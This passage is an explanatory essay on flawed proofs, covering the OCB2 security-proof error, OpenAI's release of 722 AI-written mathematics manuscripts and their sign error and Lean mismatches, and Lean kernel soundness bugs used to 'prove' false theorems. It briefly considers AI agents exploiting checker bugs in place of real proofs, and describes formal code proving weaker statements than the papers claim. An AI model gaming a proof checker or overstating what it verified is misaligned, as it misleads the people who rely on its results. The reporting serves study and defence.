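It is hard to say how many products used OCB2. Patents discouraged open-source programmers from using it, so most open cryptographic libraries never included it, although Stanford's JavaScript library did. Companies had good reason to adopt a fast ISO standard, but outsiders cannot easily tell which mode a closed product uses, because the ciphertexts from any good mode look random. This makes the use of OCB2 harder to trace than the use of a false theorem, since mathematicians can search for papers that cite the theorem.

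For products that cannot be updated at both ends, Inoue and her co-authors suggested blocking the messages that the attack needs, though they had no proof that this was enough. Another option is to attach associated data, such as a header, to every message. The tag protects this data, which is not encrypted, and all the known attacks begin with a forgery without any associated data.

The error did little damage to other research. Aoki and Yasuda's result failed for OCB2. The related modes OTR and OPP were safe because OTR uses only XE and OPP uses only a variant of XEX.

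### Other flawed security proofs

Bernstein lists several more cases from cryptography. In 2008 he reported an error in a 1999 proof by Kaoru Kurosawa and Wakaha Ogata, and in 2015 an error in a 2002 proof by Steven Galbraith, John Malone-Lee and Nigel Smart. In 2018 he and Edoardo Persichetti published counterexamples, under a plausible assumption, to two theorems from 2017.

David McGrew and Scott Fluhrer proposed the encryption mode XCB in 2004 without a proof, then changed the design and published a proof in 2007. *Security of XCB and HCTR* (2023) describes a later analysis that found the 2007 claims largely wrong. An easy attack worked on messages that did not fill a whole number of blocks. The 2023 paper still treated whole-block messages as secure and improved the security bound for them. In 2024, according to Bernstein, two groups independently pointed out an error in the 2007 proof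 and warned of the consequences for disk encryption.

A scheme with a flawed security proof isn't always broken. GCM, which protects much internet traffic, also had an error in its proof. Tetsu Iwata, Keisuke Ohashi and Minematsu found it in 2012 and gave a new proof with a weaker bound. In 2001, Victor Shoup found a gap in the 1994 proof for OAEP, a method of preparing messages for public-key encryption. Other cryptographers then found a different proof for its main use, with the RSA cipher.

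### The dispute over provable security

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticised this style of research since 2004. They argued that the theorem-and-proof approach often has limited relevance to cryptography and produces misleading papers. Their 2019 survey collects many flawed proofs. Bernstein notes that it also covers a separate problem, which is that people treat theorems as stronger than they are. For example, a theorem about OCB assumes that nobody reuses a nonce, so it does not apply to a device that reuses one.

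Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, replied in the 2006 essay *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that the critics misunderstood theoretical research in the field. The history of authenticated encryption gives defenders a good argument. Cryptographers had no formal definition of authenticated encryption until 2000, so designers could not say exactly what a scheme was supposed to prevent. Rogaway writes on his page *OCB* that the problem was "routinely being solved incorrectly" before then.

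OCB2 supports both sides. The proof gave people unjustified confidence for fourteen years, but Inoue and Minematsu also found the attack by reading it, and they could tell what to repair from the rule that had been violated. Minematsu concluded that the quality of proofs matters and that active checking by third parties matters even more.

### What machine-checked proofs change

Cryptographers can use a computer for part of that checking. EasyCrypt is a proof assistant designed for reduction proofs, and in 2024 researchers published a proof in it for ML-KEM, a new American standard for agreeing on secret keys. The faulty step in OCB2's proof could not have passed such a check. To use the theorem about XE and XEX, the author would have had to prove that the attacker in the reduction obeys the rule, and that proof would have failed for a shortened ciphertext.

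These tools did not immediately replace conventional proofs. XOCB, a relative of OCB, appeared at Eurocrypt in 2023. Its designers included Inoue and Minematsu, who had helped expose the flaw in OCB2 but missed a similar error in their own work. Liénardy found in *Padding-based forgeries in the mode XOCB* that XOCB's treatment of incomplete blocks allows trivial forgeries, and traced the flaw to the security proof. The effort required has been one obstacle to formalisation, but it is a weaker excuse in 2026, when AI agents can formalise the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days.

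With a proof assistant, the OCB3 theorem would also have had to include the hidden condition on nonces. Someone would still have had to copy that condition into the internet specification, and programmers would still have had to enforce it. A proof assistant cannot check whether the formal definition of a forgery covers everything a real attacker can do, or whether a product follows the scheme in the proof.

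## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts: one sign error and three withdrawn papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, and on October 7 it withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. This small error cascade was caught less than a day after publication, whereas the flaw in OCB2's security proof went unnoticed for fourteen years.

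Many of the other manuscripts came with Lean code, which rules out this kind of error in whatever the code proves. Readers still had to check whether the code proved the theorem in the paper, and in dozens of cases it did not.

### How the model produced the manuscripts

The manuscripts cover 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%.

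Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a reader can sometimes confirm with a short calculation, as with the number 16 and Grunwald's theorem. Someone has to follow a general proof from beginning to end to check it.

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only those ten. For the others, outsiders cannot see which approaches the model tried and abandoned.

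OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study and set rules for revising and citing the manuscripts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion". The remaining work includes refereeing, which Greiffenhagen's interviewees said takes eight to ten hours per paper. At that rate, one report on each of the 722 manuscripts would take between 5,800 and 7,200 hours. This estimate is probably too low, since one manuscript alone runs to 199 pages.

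### Why sources give both 42% and 45%

Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. On November 12, Xena put the share of papers with some Lean code at around 45%. Some of that code proves only intermediate results, so the share of papers whose main theorem Lean has checked must be lower than 45%. The later figure may also include code written after early October, because OpenAI had promised to keep adding formalisations.

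The repository's introduction warned readers that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes its statement that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The results in all three withdrawn papers were unformalized.

### The sign error

One of the three, *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, concerns the Hodge conjecture. Topologists describe the holes in a shape with objects called cohomology classes. If the shape is defined by polynomial equations, some of these classes come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. These classes all satisfy a certain condition, and mathematicians call any class that satisfies it a Hodge class. The Hodge conjecture is the converse, that every Hodge class is a combination, with rational coefficients,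 of classes that come from these smaller shapes.

An abelian variety is a shape whose points can be added together, and an abelian eightfold is one with eight complex dimensions. Weil classes are Hodge classes on certain abelian varieties. André Weil proposed them in the 1970s as possible counterexamples to the Hodge conjecture, and they have been a standard test of it since.

The error spread in four steps.

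1. The argument counted an operation as +1 when the correct value was −1.
2. With the correct sign, a total that had to be zero was not zero.
3. A classical theorem that the proof relied on therefore no longer applied, and the first manuscript lost its proof.
4. Two other manuscripts had borrowed the construction, so they lost their proofs too.

A simpler example, unrelated to abelian varieties, shows how one wrong sign can do this. When the hair on the surface of a doughnut with two holes is combed, the combing fails at some points, where the hair may spread out from the point (a source), run into it (a sink), or come in from two sides and leave by the other two (a saddle). Each source or sink counts as +1 and each saddle as −1. A theorem of Heinz Hopf's implies that a smooth combing with no such points exists exactly when the total is zero. One combing of this surface has a source, a sink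 and four saddles, so the total is 1 + 1 − 4 = −2 and no smooth combing exists. An author who counts one of the saddles as +1 gets 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0 and wrongly concludes from Hopf's theorem that a smooth combing exists. The theorem is correct, but the author made a mistake in checking its hypothesis, as with the theorem about Wronskians and *x*|*x*|.

OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn manuscript and said it was withdrawing only the proofs. The three proofs have gaps, but nobody has shown that the theorems are false. Fixing the shared construction might repair all three.

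### Other dependencies inside the release

OpenAI could find the affected manuscripts quickly, probably because all three came from one model and were in one repository. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith had a harder job with Baker's theorem, which other people had used for decades.

Other manuscripts in the release also depend on one another. Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the model's 62-page solution relies on two other new results in the release, one about elliptic curves and one called *Fontaine–Mazur modularity at the prime 2*. Nobody had confirmed either by October 10. An error in either would leave the problem unsolved, however carefully specialists had read the 62 pages.

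The 199-page manuscript is better verified. It proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which limits how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from its predicted value. Four other papers in the release cite it. It has Lean code, and someone outside OpenAI has replicated the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in the human-checked library Mathlib, so a reader can compare it with the paper in minutes. If some proofs in a release have to be left unformalised, the most important ones to formalise are those that others depend on.

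### The other corrections

OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts in the same update. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), lists the changes: repairs to proofs, corrections to statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and a fix to one outdated citation. OpenAI also updated the references in another 13 manuscripts, according to the technology outlet 机器之心, in *刚刚，OpenAI撤回了三篇AI数学论文，竟是因为符号写错了* (2026). A spokesperson said OpenAI would correct errors where it could and withdraw papers it could not fix.

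The corrected statements need more attention from users than the repaired proofs, because a paper that used the original version of a statement may have relied on the part that changed.

Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics. The three withdrawals and 14 revisions affected 2.4% of the manuscripts, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because it counts only the errors people had found in about a day. Five weeks later, Xena still mentioned only the three withdrawals.

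The speed of publication also drew protests. 金融界 reports that a group of professional mathematicians called the simultaneous release of more than 700 documents a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. The Fields medallist Terence Tao reposted their statement.

### When Lean proves a different theorem

Statement fidelity means that a formal statement has the same meaning as the theorem in the paper. Lean's kernel cannot check this because the paper is not part of its input.

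Xena uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious translation into Lean is that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean still accepts it as meaningful, although it would reject any attempted proof. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive fixes the statement.

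Anyone who tried to complete the proof would discover this mistake. A statement that is too weak is harder to notice, as with extra groups in the list of simple groups. Suppose the formal version covered only exponents that are multiples of 4. Fermat proved the case *n* = 4, and the other multiples follow because, for example, *a*⁸ = (*a*²)⁴. Lean would accept the proof, but a file called "Fermat's Last Theorem" would leave out the hard part. Real formalisations can go wrong in similar ways, by covering only one part of a theorem that has several, adding a hypothesis or restricting a parameter.

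Of the 290 results in the October release that have Lean code, Xena found about 38, or 13%, where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One is a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960. The conjecture predicts that multiplicity, a number that measures how singular a shape is at a point, cannot fall when one passes from a local ring to a flat extension of it. In the paper, OpenAI claims a proof with no restriction on dimension or characteristic, but the main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Xena calls "already an impressive achievement".

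The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) believes the code for the paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem. The homotopy hypothesis is Grothendieck's idea of describing spaces by ∞-groupoids, and it was the subject of Kapranov and Voevodsky's false theorem.

OpenAI had published the code to accompany the papers and had never claimed that the code proved the main theorems. Xena's impression is that some formalisations were unfinished when the release date came. But readers could easily assume that the main theorems had been checked. *OpenAI Math Collection*, for instance, puts a "Lean" badge on every group of papers with a formalisation in the repository, whether Lean checked a main theorem or only a corollary.

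The count of 38 also leaves out subtler mistakes, such as a wrong definition inside a statement that looks right. Xena had no particular reason to expect them, but many of the papers had not yet been checked for them. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) gives some idea of how often formal statements can fail to match the original problems. It tested Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Aristotle produced a verified proof for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of the formal statements were correct, so at least 30% of the problems had a verified proof of the wrong statement. OpenAI's release involved a different system and different problems, so this is not an estimate of its error rate.

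Benchmarks for theorem provers have similar faults. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* audits five widely used Lean benchmarks and reports 4,833 findings. A computer could certify 398 of them, including statements with counterexamples and statements that are true only because their hypotheses can never hold.

Statements are hardest to check in fields where Mathlib lacks the basic definitions. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib before anyone can begin a proof. This may be why the withdrawn paper on Weil classes had no Lean code. If so, sign errors are more likely to survive in the fields where a formalisation would be hardest to trust.

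### When the written proof is a different proof

The formal statement can match the paper's theorem while the formal proof follows another route. The theorem is then proved, but nobody has checked the argument in the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one. The paper accepts that a bare verdict of true or false can be useful. But it argues that mathematicians are unlikely to read millions of lines of Lean, so they will learn from the written argument even if it is wrong, and future AI systems will train on it. It adds that no existing AI system can guarantee a faithful translation between written and Lean proofs.

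Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, reports that computer scientist Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich audited papers from OpenAI and Axiom and 29 other AI-assisted proofs. Vechev found that both kinds of mismatch were widespread. Some of the code did not correctly state the paper's main theorem, and in several cases the paper's method differed from the code's logic. Cole does not report how many proofs had each problem.

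The group then built HumanLean, which produces formalisations for human readers that clearly show the assumptions and the results taken from other papers. They used it to formalise nine papers on various topics, and human reviewers found no mismatches. This is encouraging, but nine papers are too few to rule out even a fairly high error rate. If one formalisation in five had a mismatch, a sample of nine would still contain none about 13% of the time.

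Leonardo de Moura, a co-founder of the organisation that develops Lean, agreed that "mistakes in stating problems are serious". He was less concerned about differences in a proof's argument, since Lean has verified the theorem either way, and he doubted that another AI tool was the solution.

De Moura is right about anyone who only cites the theorem. But mathematicians also reuse methods, and in the October cascade the two dependent manuscripts had used a construction from the first. Even if the first paper had come with a correct Lean proof of its theorem using a different argument, the construction in the written version would still have been wrong, and both dependent papers would still have failed.

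### The audits of the August results

Two months earlier, on August 1, 2026, OpenAI had published a smaller set, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers subjects from coding theory to quantum information. thezvi quotes the company's account of the work in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the prices of OpenAI's existing Sol model. The model that found the solutions then helped people write the manuscripts and afterwards formalised the results. Because there were only ten results, reviewers could examine every one.

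Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, assessed how much was checked in each of 18 reports on the ten chapters. They did not try to reconstruct all the proofs themselves. They had contributed to some of the reports, so they were not independent judges of those. No confirmed error in a main result remained.

One apparent error turned out to be the auditors' own mistake. Chapter 6 is about two players who can use quantum entanglement and play the same game many times in parallel. An early audit, in which the Sienickis took part, found a lemma whose condition seemed reversed.

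The condition requires that if the players win every round in a set *D*, their chance of losing, averaged over the other rounds, is more than some number δ. At least one of those other rounds then has a winning chance below 1 − δ. Adding that round to *D* multiplies the chance of winning all of *D* by less than 1 − δ, so repeating the step makes this chance very small. The auditors read the condition with "winning" in place of "losing". That version would be useless, because players who always win satisfy it and their chance of winning never falls.

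The formula in the manuscript was correct. It represents losing by the symbol for winning with a bar on top, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The Sienickis withdrew their objection after looking at the typeset page. Their criticism was sound for the formula they had read, but the lemma is correct, so anyone who repeats the criticism now is spreading an error.

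Chapter 8 is the least settled. It proves Ehrhart's conjecture, which limits the volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. One report recommended minor revision. The other recommended major revision because several analytic steps were too compressed to check independently, though it gave no counterexample. A later paper by Liu describes the shapes that reach the maximum volume, but it does not test the proof that no shape exceeds that maximum.

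Other chapters have firmer support, though the type of evidence varies.

| August result | Evidence the audit cites | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the Cohn–Elkies bound on sphere packing in high dimensions | a reviewer recalculated the central constant, about 0.6044 | many of the analytic estimates |
| Existence of a non-sofic group, which finite permutations cannot approximate | two later papers reuse the method | neither checks the original proof line by line |
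| Connes's rigidity conjecture is false | Zhou found a separate counterexample, a pair of groups | OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family |
| The closest vector problem is hard to approximate | Song proved a stronger result | whether definitions and assumptions match; some abbreviated calculations |
| Lower bounds for computing the permanent | three favourable reports on the proofs and parameters | how much of the method is new |
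| A recursive colouring construction | one favourable report | no second report |

Zhou's counterexample refutes Connes's conjecture even if OpenAI's proof has a gap. However, Zhou and Liu both disclosed help from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Their work is independent of OpenAI's project, but two models from one company may share weaknesses, so it is weaker confirmation than work done without OpenAI's models.

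The reports mostly concern the written mathematics. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) found that a person would have to read only 0.263% of the Lean code in the August repository, or about one line in 380, to judge whether the formal statements are right. But few people can do this. For Connes's conjecture, a reader must decide whether the Lean definitions of the groups, their algebras and the relation between those algebras match what Connes meant. That takes a specialist in the field who also reads Lean fluently and can spare several days. Some of the outside reports compared formal statements with the manuscripts, but according to OpenAI's own records, no human expert in the relevant field had checked them.

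## The false proof that Lean accepted

On July 25, 2026, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with AI assistance, containing a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a soundness bug. Nanoda, a separate program for rechecking Lean proofs, accepted it too. The error was different in some of OpenAI's manuscripts, which later came with valid Lean proofs of the wrong statement.

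Lothar Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Paulson (2026), who created Isabelle, notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that extensive testing has found no counterexample.

Kumar's file contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug as issue 14576 in Lean's public list. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later. They released a corrected version the same day.

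### What the kernel failed to check

Every expression in Lean has a type. The type of 3 is the natural numbers, for example, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. The kernel therefore checks a proof by checking types. If it accepts a badly typed expression, that expression may pass as a proof of a statement it does not prove.

The bug was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which are types defined by the ways of building their members. A natural number, for instance, is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. Suppose we define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This type is nested, because its definition puts trees inside another type, lists. The kernel generates an auxiliary type that stands for "list of trees" and works with that instead.

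Some types also have a phantom parameter, which their contents never mention. For example, a type of measurements might take a unit such as metres as its parameter but store only a number. When a nested definition used such a type, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An author could exploit this by supplying a badly typed expression.

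Nobody would do this by accident while writing ordinary Lean, because the elaborator, the part of Lean that processes what people type, catches the bad expression before it reaches the kernel. An attacker can bypass the elaborator by writing a metaprogram, a program that produces Lean definitions and proofs, and using it to send the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker can also bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files or changing the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject bad definitions without relying on any other part of Lean.

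De Moura describes the fault as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Independent work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro supports the logic, showing that it is free of contradictions exactly when standard set theory, with an added axiom about very large infinite sets, is free of them. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) also proved that for a large class of statements about numbers, which includes the Collatz conjecture, Lean's logic can prove a statement exactly when this set theory can. A correct disproof of the conjecture in Lean would therefore have meant that a disproof existed in this set theory too.

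### Why one contradiction is enough

Suppose we have proved both a statement P and its opposite, not-P. Let Q be any statement. From P, we can conclude "P or Q". But not-P rules out P, which leaves Q. A single contradiction therefore lets us prove every statement, including the opposite of every theorem.

*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses the fault to prove that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number *n* gives 0 = *n*, so all numbers are equal. Kumar's choice of the Collatz conjecture was therefore arbitrary, and the same method would have "proved" the conjecture just as easily.

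In principle Grunwald's theorem also implied every statement, because it contradicted true theorems. It did little harm because number theorists treat a contradiction as a sign of an error, so they gave up the theorem instead of deducing new ones from the contradiction. Lean's kernel has no such safeguard, and once it has accepted a proof of a contradiction, it will accept a proof of any statement.

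A kernel bug also casts doubt on more results than a false theorem does, because every result Lean has checked depends on the kernel. Most of those results are probably fine, since their proofs do not use the bug, but the old check no longer shows which ones. Fortunately, people can recheck them mechanically by running the same proofs through a corrected kernel.

### How one file passed two checkers

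Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in a different programming language from the official kernel, so that a mistake in one would be unlikely to appear in the other. As intended, nanoda avoided the official kernel's mistake and checked the expression that the kernel skipped. But the version that accepted Kumar's file had a different bug, in how it checked projections. A projection extracts one component of a structure, such as the first coordinate of a point, and includes the name of the structure's type. That version of nanoda did not verify the name.

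Kumar's file used both bugs. The official kernel never checked the expression in the phantom position, so the file could put any expression there, including one that the old nanoda would wrongly accept. Lean's release notes (2026) warn that this makes the kernel bug easy to combine with unrelated bugs in other checkers.

Independent checkers protect much better against honest mistakes than against people, or AI systems, that search for weaknesses. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one faulty proof in a million, independently of each other. A proof with an accidental error would then pass both about once in a trillion times. But someone who knows a bug in each checker can write a file that passes both every time.

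Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the file. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since it took two distinct bugs to defeat it, but that users need current versions of both programs. Kumar thought the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner suggested that the discoveries came close together because models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

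A third checker, Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was translated from the kernel's. Carneiro is proving that lean4lean is correct, but the proof did not yet cover inductive types. According to de Moura, finishing it would have exposed the bug.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a sceptical paper about automated proof, attributes nanoda's failure to "shared architectural blind spots", but that phrase describes lean4lean better. Updating nanoda was enough to make it reject this file, whereas a checker that copies the official code adds little protection however carefully users update it.

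### Other faults found in 2026

The Collatz file was one of several discoveries that year, many of them made with AI. Searches with Claude found seven soundness bugs in Rocq. In Lean, Patrick Hulin found a kernel bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on July 22, three days before Kumar published his file. Hulin's bug mattered less. According to Lean's release notes, the attacker's metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug did not affect people who used comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs that may be dishonest, whereas Kumar's method worked even against that tool.

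After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. It found more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. According to Lean's notes for the August 10 release, some of these mistakes were not known to allow a false proof, but one was a soundness bug that affected users of comparator unless they also ran a checker such as nanoda. Version 4.34.0 then fixed three further soundness problems that OpenAI had reported. An OpenAI agent turned one of these into two different proofs of a contradiction, according to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026).

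In September the security company Trail of Bits produced a false Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces it to a fault in a function that extracts part of a text string, not to a kernel bug. For a certain extreme input, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string.

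Normally only the logical definition matters in a proof. But Lean also has a command, native_decide, that runs compiled code and accepts the answer without checking it, which is faster for long calculations. By combining the logical definition with the compiled code's answer, the company "proved" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and then derived Fermat's theorem from this contradiction.

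*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* explains that native_decide extends the trusted base from the kernel to the whole compiler. Lean records this choice as an extra axiom, so readers who checked the Fermat proof's axiom list could see that the proof relied on the compiler. But axiom lists did not reveal proofs that exploited the July kernel bug, such as Brossard's proof of 0 = 1, for which Lean reported no axioms.

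| Fault | Where it was | What protected a careful user |
|---|---|---|
| Hulin's bug, fixed July 22 | kernel | comparator |
| Bug behind the Collatz file, fixed July 28 | kernel | an up-to-date nanoda |
| Mistakes found with OpenAI's help, fixed by August 10 | kernel | nanoda |
| Trail of Bits' string bug, published in September | compiled code | the list of axioms |

Code that has been proved correct can also depend on faulty software. *who watches the watchers*, on Gopinathan's website kirancodes.me, describes a test of lean-zip, a file-compression program with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A Claude agent ran the program more than 105 million times on varied inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found one in Lean's runtime, the software that any compiled Lean program needs to run. The proof was about the compression functions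 and did not cover the runtime.

### Were existing results affected?

Brossard advised organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their proofs with the corrected kernel. The highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires a mathematical proof that a product matches its specification. If a company had used Lean for such a proof, the bug would have made the check behind its certificate unreliable, even if the proof was sound. A company that had downloaded Lean code from strangers would have more reason to worry, because a metaprogram hidden in that code could have exploited the bug.

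Neither Brossard nor de Moura names an established theorem whose proof used the bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) considers whether AI agents might have exploited such bugs instead of finding a real proof, and reports that he had not seen an agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to. That is reassuring, though an attempt could have gone unnoticed.

The evidence for the library Mathlib is better. By October, Lean came with several additional checkers, including con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that con-leche has its own consistency proof, which shows that any collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche cannot accept one if the proof is right and the set theory is consistent. It checks all of Mathlib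 in about 100 seconds.

This argument still relies on other software being correct. The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so a bug in the kernel could have hidden a mistake in the proof. The compiler that turned con-leche into a running program could also have a bug. To reduce the second risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. The two versions use different compilers and runtimes, which are unlikely to share a bug.

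In November, when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in Lean, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

Rechecking very large projects is harder. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines of code, Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million, and another recent project has more than 50 million. De Moura says that the current method of exporting a project to outside checkers does not scale to the projects now planned, which reach a billion lines. The longest AI-written proofs are therefore the hardest to recheck, and people are also least likely to read them.

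### How much a kernel should contain

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* gives three ways to deal with doubts about a kernel: check its results with an independent program, prove the kernel correct, or keep it small enough for people to check. Lean's developers have concentrated on the first two. Paulson argues for the third, and thinks Lean's design makes it difficult.

Lean stores each proof as an object so that another program can check it later. Paulson (2026), in *Why not just use Lean?*, considers these objects an unnecessary burden and says Robin Milner's key insight was that they are not needed. In the 1970s Milner designed a programming language in which a proof assistant could have a special type for theorems. Only the rules of inference can create a member of this type. The rest of the program can combine these rules freely but cannot create a theorem any other way, so the computer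 does not have to keep a proof after carrying out its steps. Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants use this approach.

Paulson compares storing proof objects to towing a spare car everywhere on a trailer. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, Lean's kernel accepted a false proof, and an independent checker failed to catch the error too.

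He wrote this on July 30. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda caught every mistake OpenAI's system had found in the official kernel. This showed that a second checker can reject a proof that the first one accepts, although the mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from a false theorem that anyone believed. De Moura also argues that stored proofs allow the kernel to run in its own process, where a malicious metaprogram cannot interfere with it.

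Paulson also criticizes Lean's kernel for containing too much. Isabelle's developers derived inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic principles, outside the kernel. The derivations were tedious, but a mistake in one cannot lead to a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. Lean's kernel handles inductive types directly, so a mistake there can allow a contradiction to be proved.

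Lean's history supports Paulson on this point. Carneiro's paper *Lean4Lean* notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version. The developers then extended the kernel for Lean 4, mostly to make it faster, and the additions introduced soundness bugs. One addition was nested inductive types, the feature at fault in July. Paulson does not claim that small kernels are perfect. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though he says there have been few.

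Breitner thinks the worries about nested types went too far. He always found the theory behind them plausible, but the kernel's implementation involves complicated bookkeeping, where programming mistakes are likely. Paulson was unsure why systems like Lean could not derive such features from something simpler. In August, Breitner announced a tool that derives nested types in this way, with proofs that they obey the expected rules. He later extended it to build every kind of inductive type in Lean from five basic ones.

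Lean's developers have kept proof objects and are trying to simplify the kernel. Arthur Adjedj is revising the official kernel and writing smaller ones, while Breitner updates con-leche and its consistency proof to match the changes.

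## The Nimrod aircraft safety case

After the Collatz bug, anyone could recheck old Lean proofs with a corrected kernel, but no program can check a safety case, so people have to read it and judge whether the evidence supports the claims. In March 2005 the British Ministry of Defence finished a safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had rated the danger of such a fire "Tolerable".

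In December 2007 the Defence Secretary asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes of the loss of Nimrod XV230. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. This conclusion is in the executive summary, which a training company reprints as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

### Fuel next to a hot duct

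XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter service, in 1969. The Nimrod's cross-feed duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that crews could shut engines down and restart them in flight. According to *Risk management*, in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, the duct passed close to fuel pipes and ran through the bottom of a bay where fuel could pool. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) puts the hot pipes at 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the compartment, and it had no automatic system for putting out fires.

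British Aerospace, later part of BAE Systems, added another hot-air duct in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source of the fuel, and a leaking coupling the next most likely. There was little physical evidence, because enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE Systems as saying the cause "will never finally be determined".

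Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot ducts ignited the fuel, so a safety case that dealt with the ducts would have covered the danger whether the fuel came from an overflow or a leak.

### From "Open" to "Tolerable"

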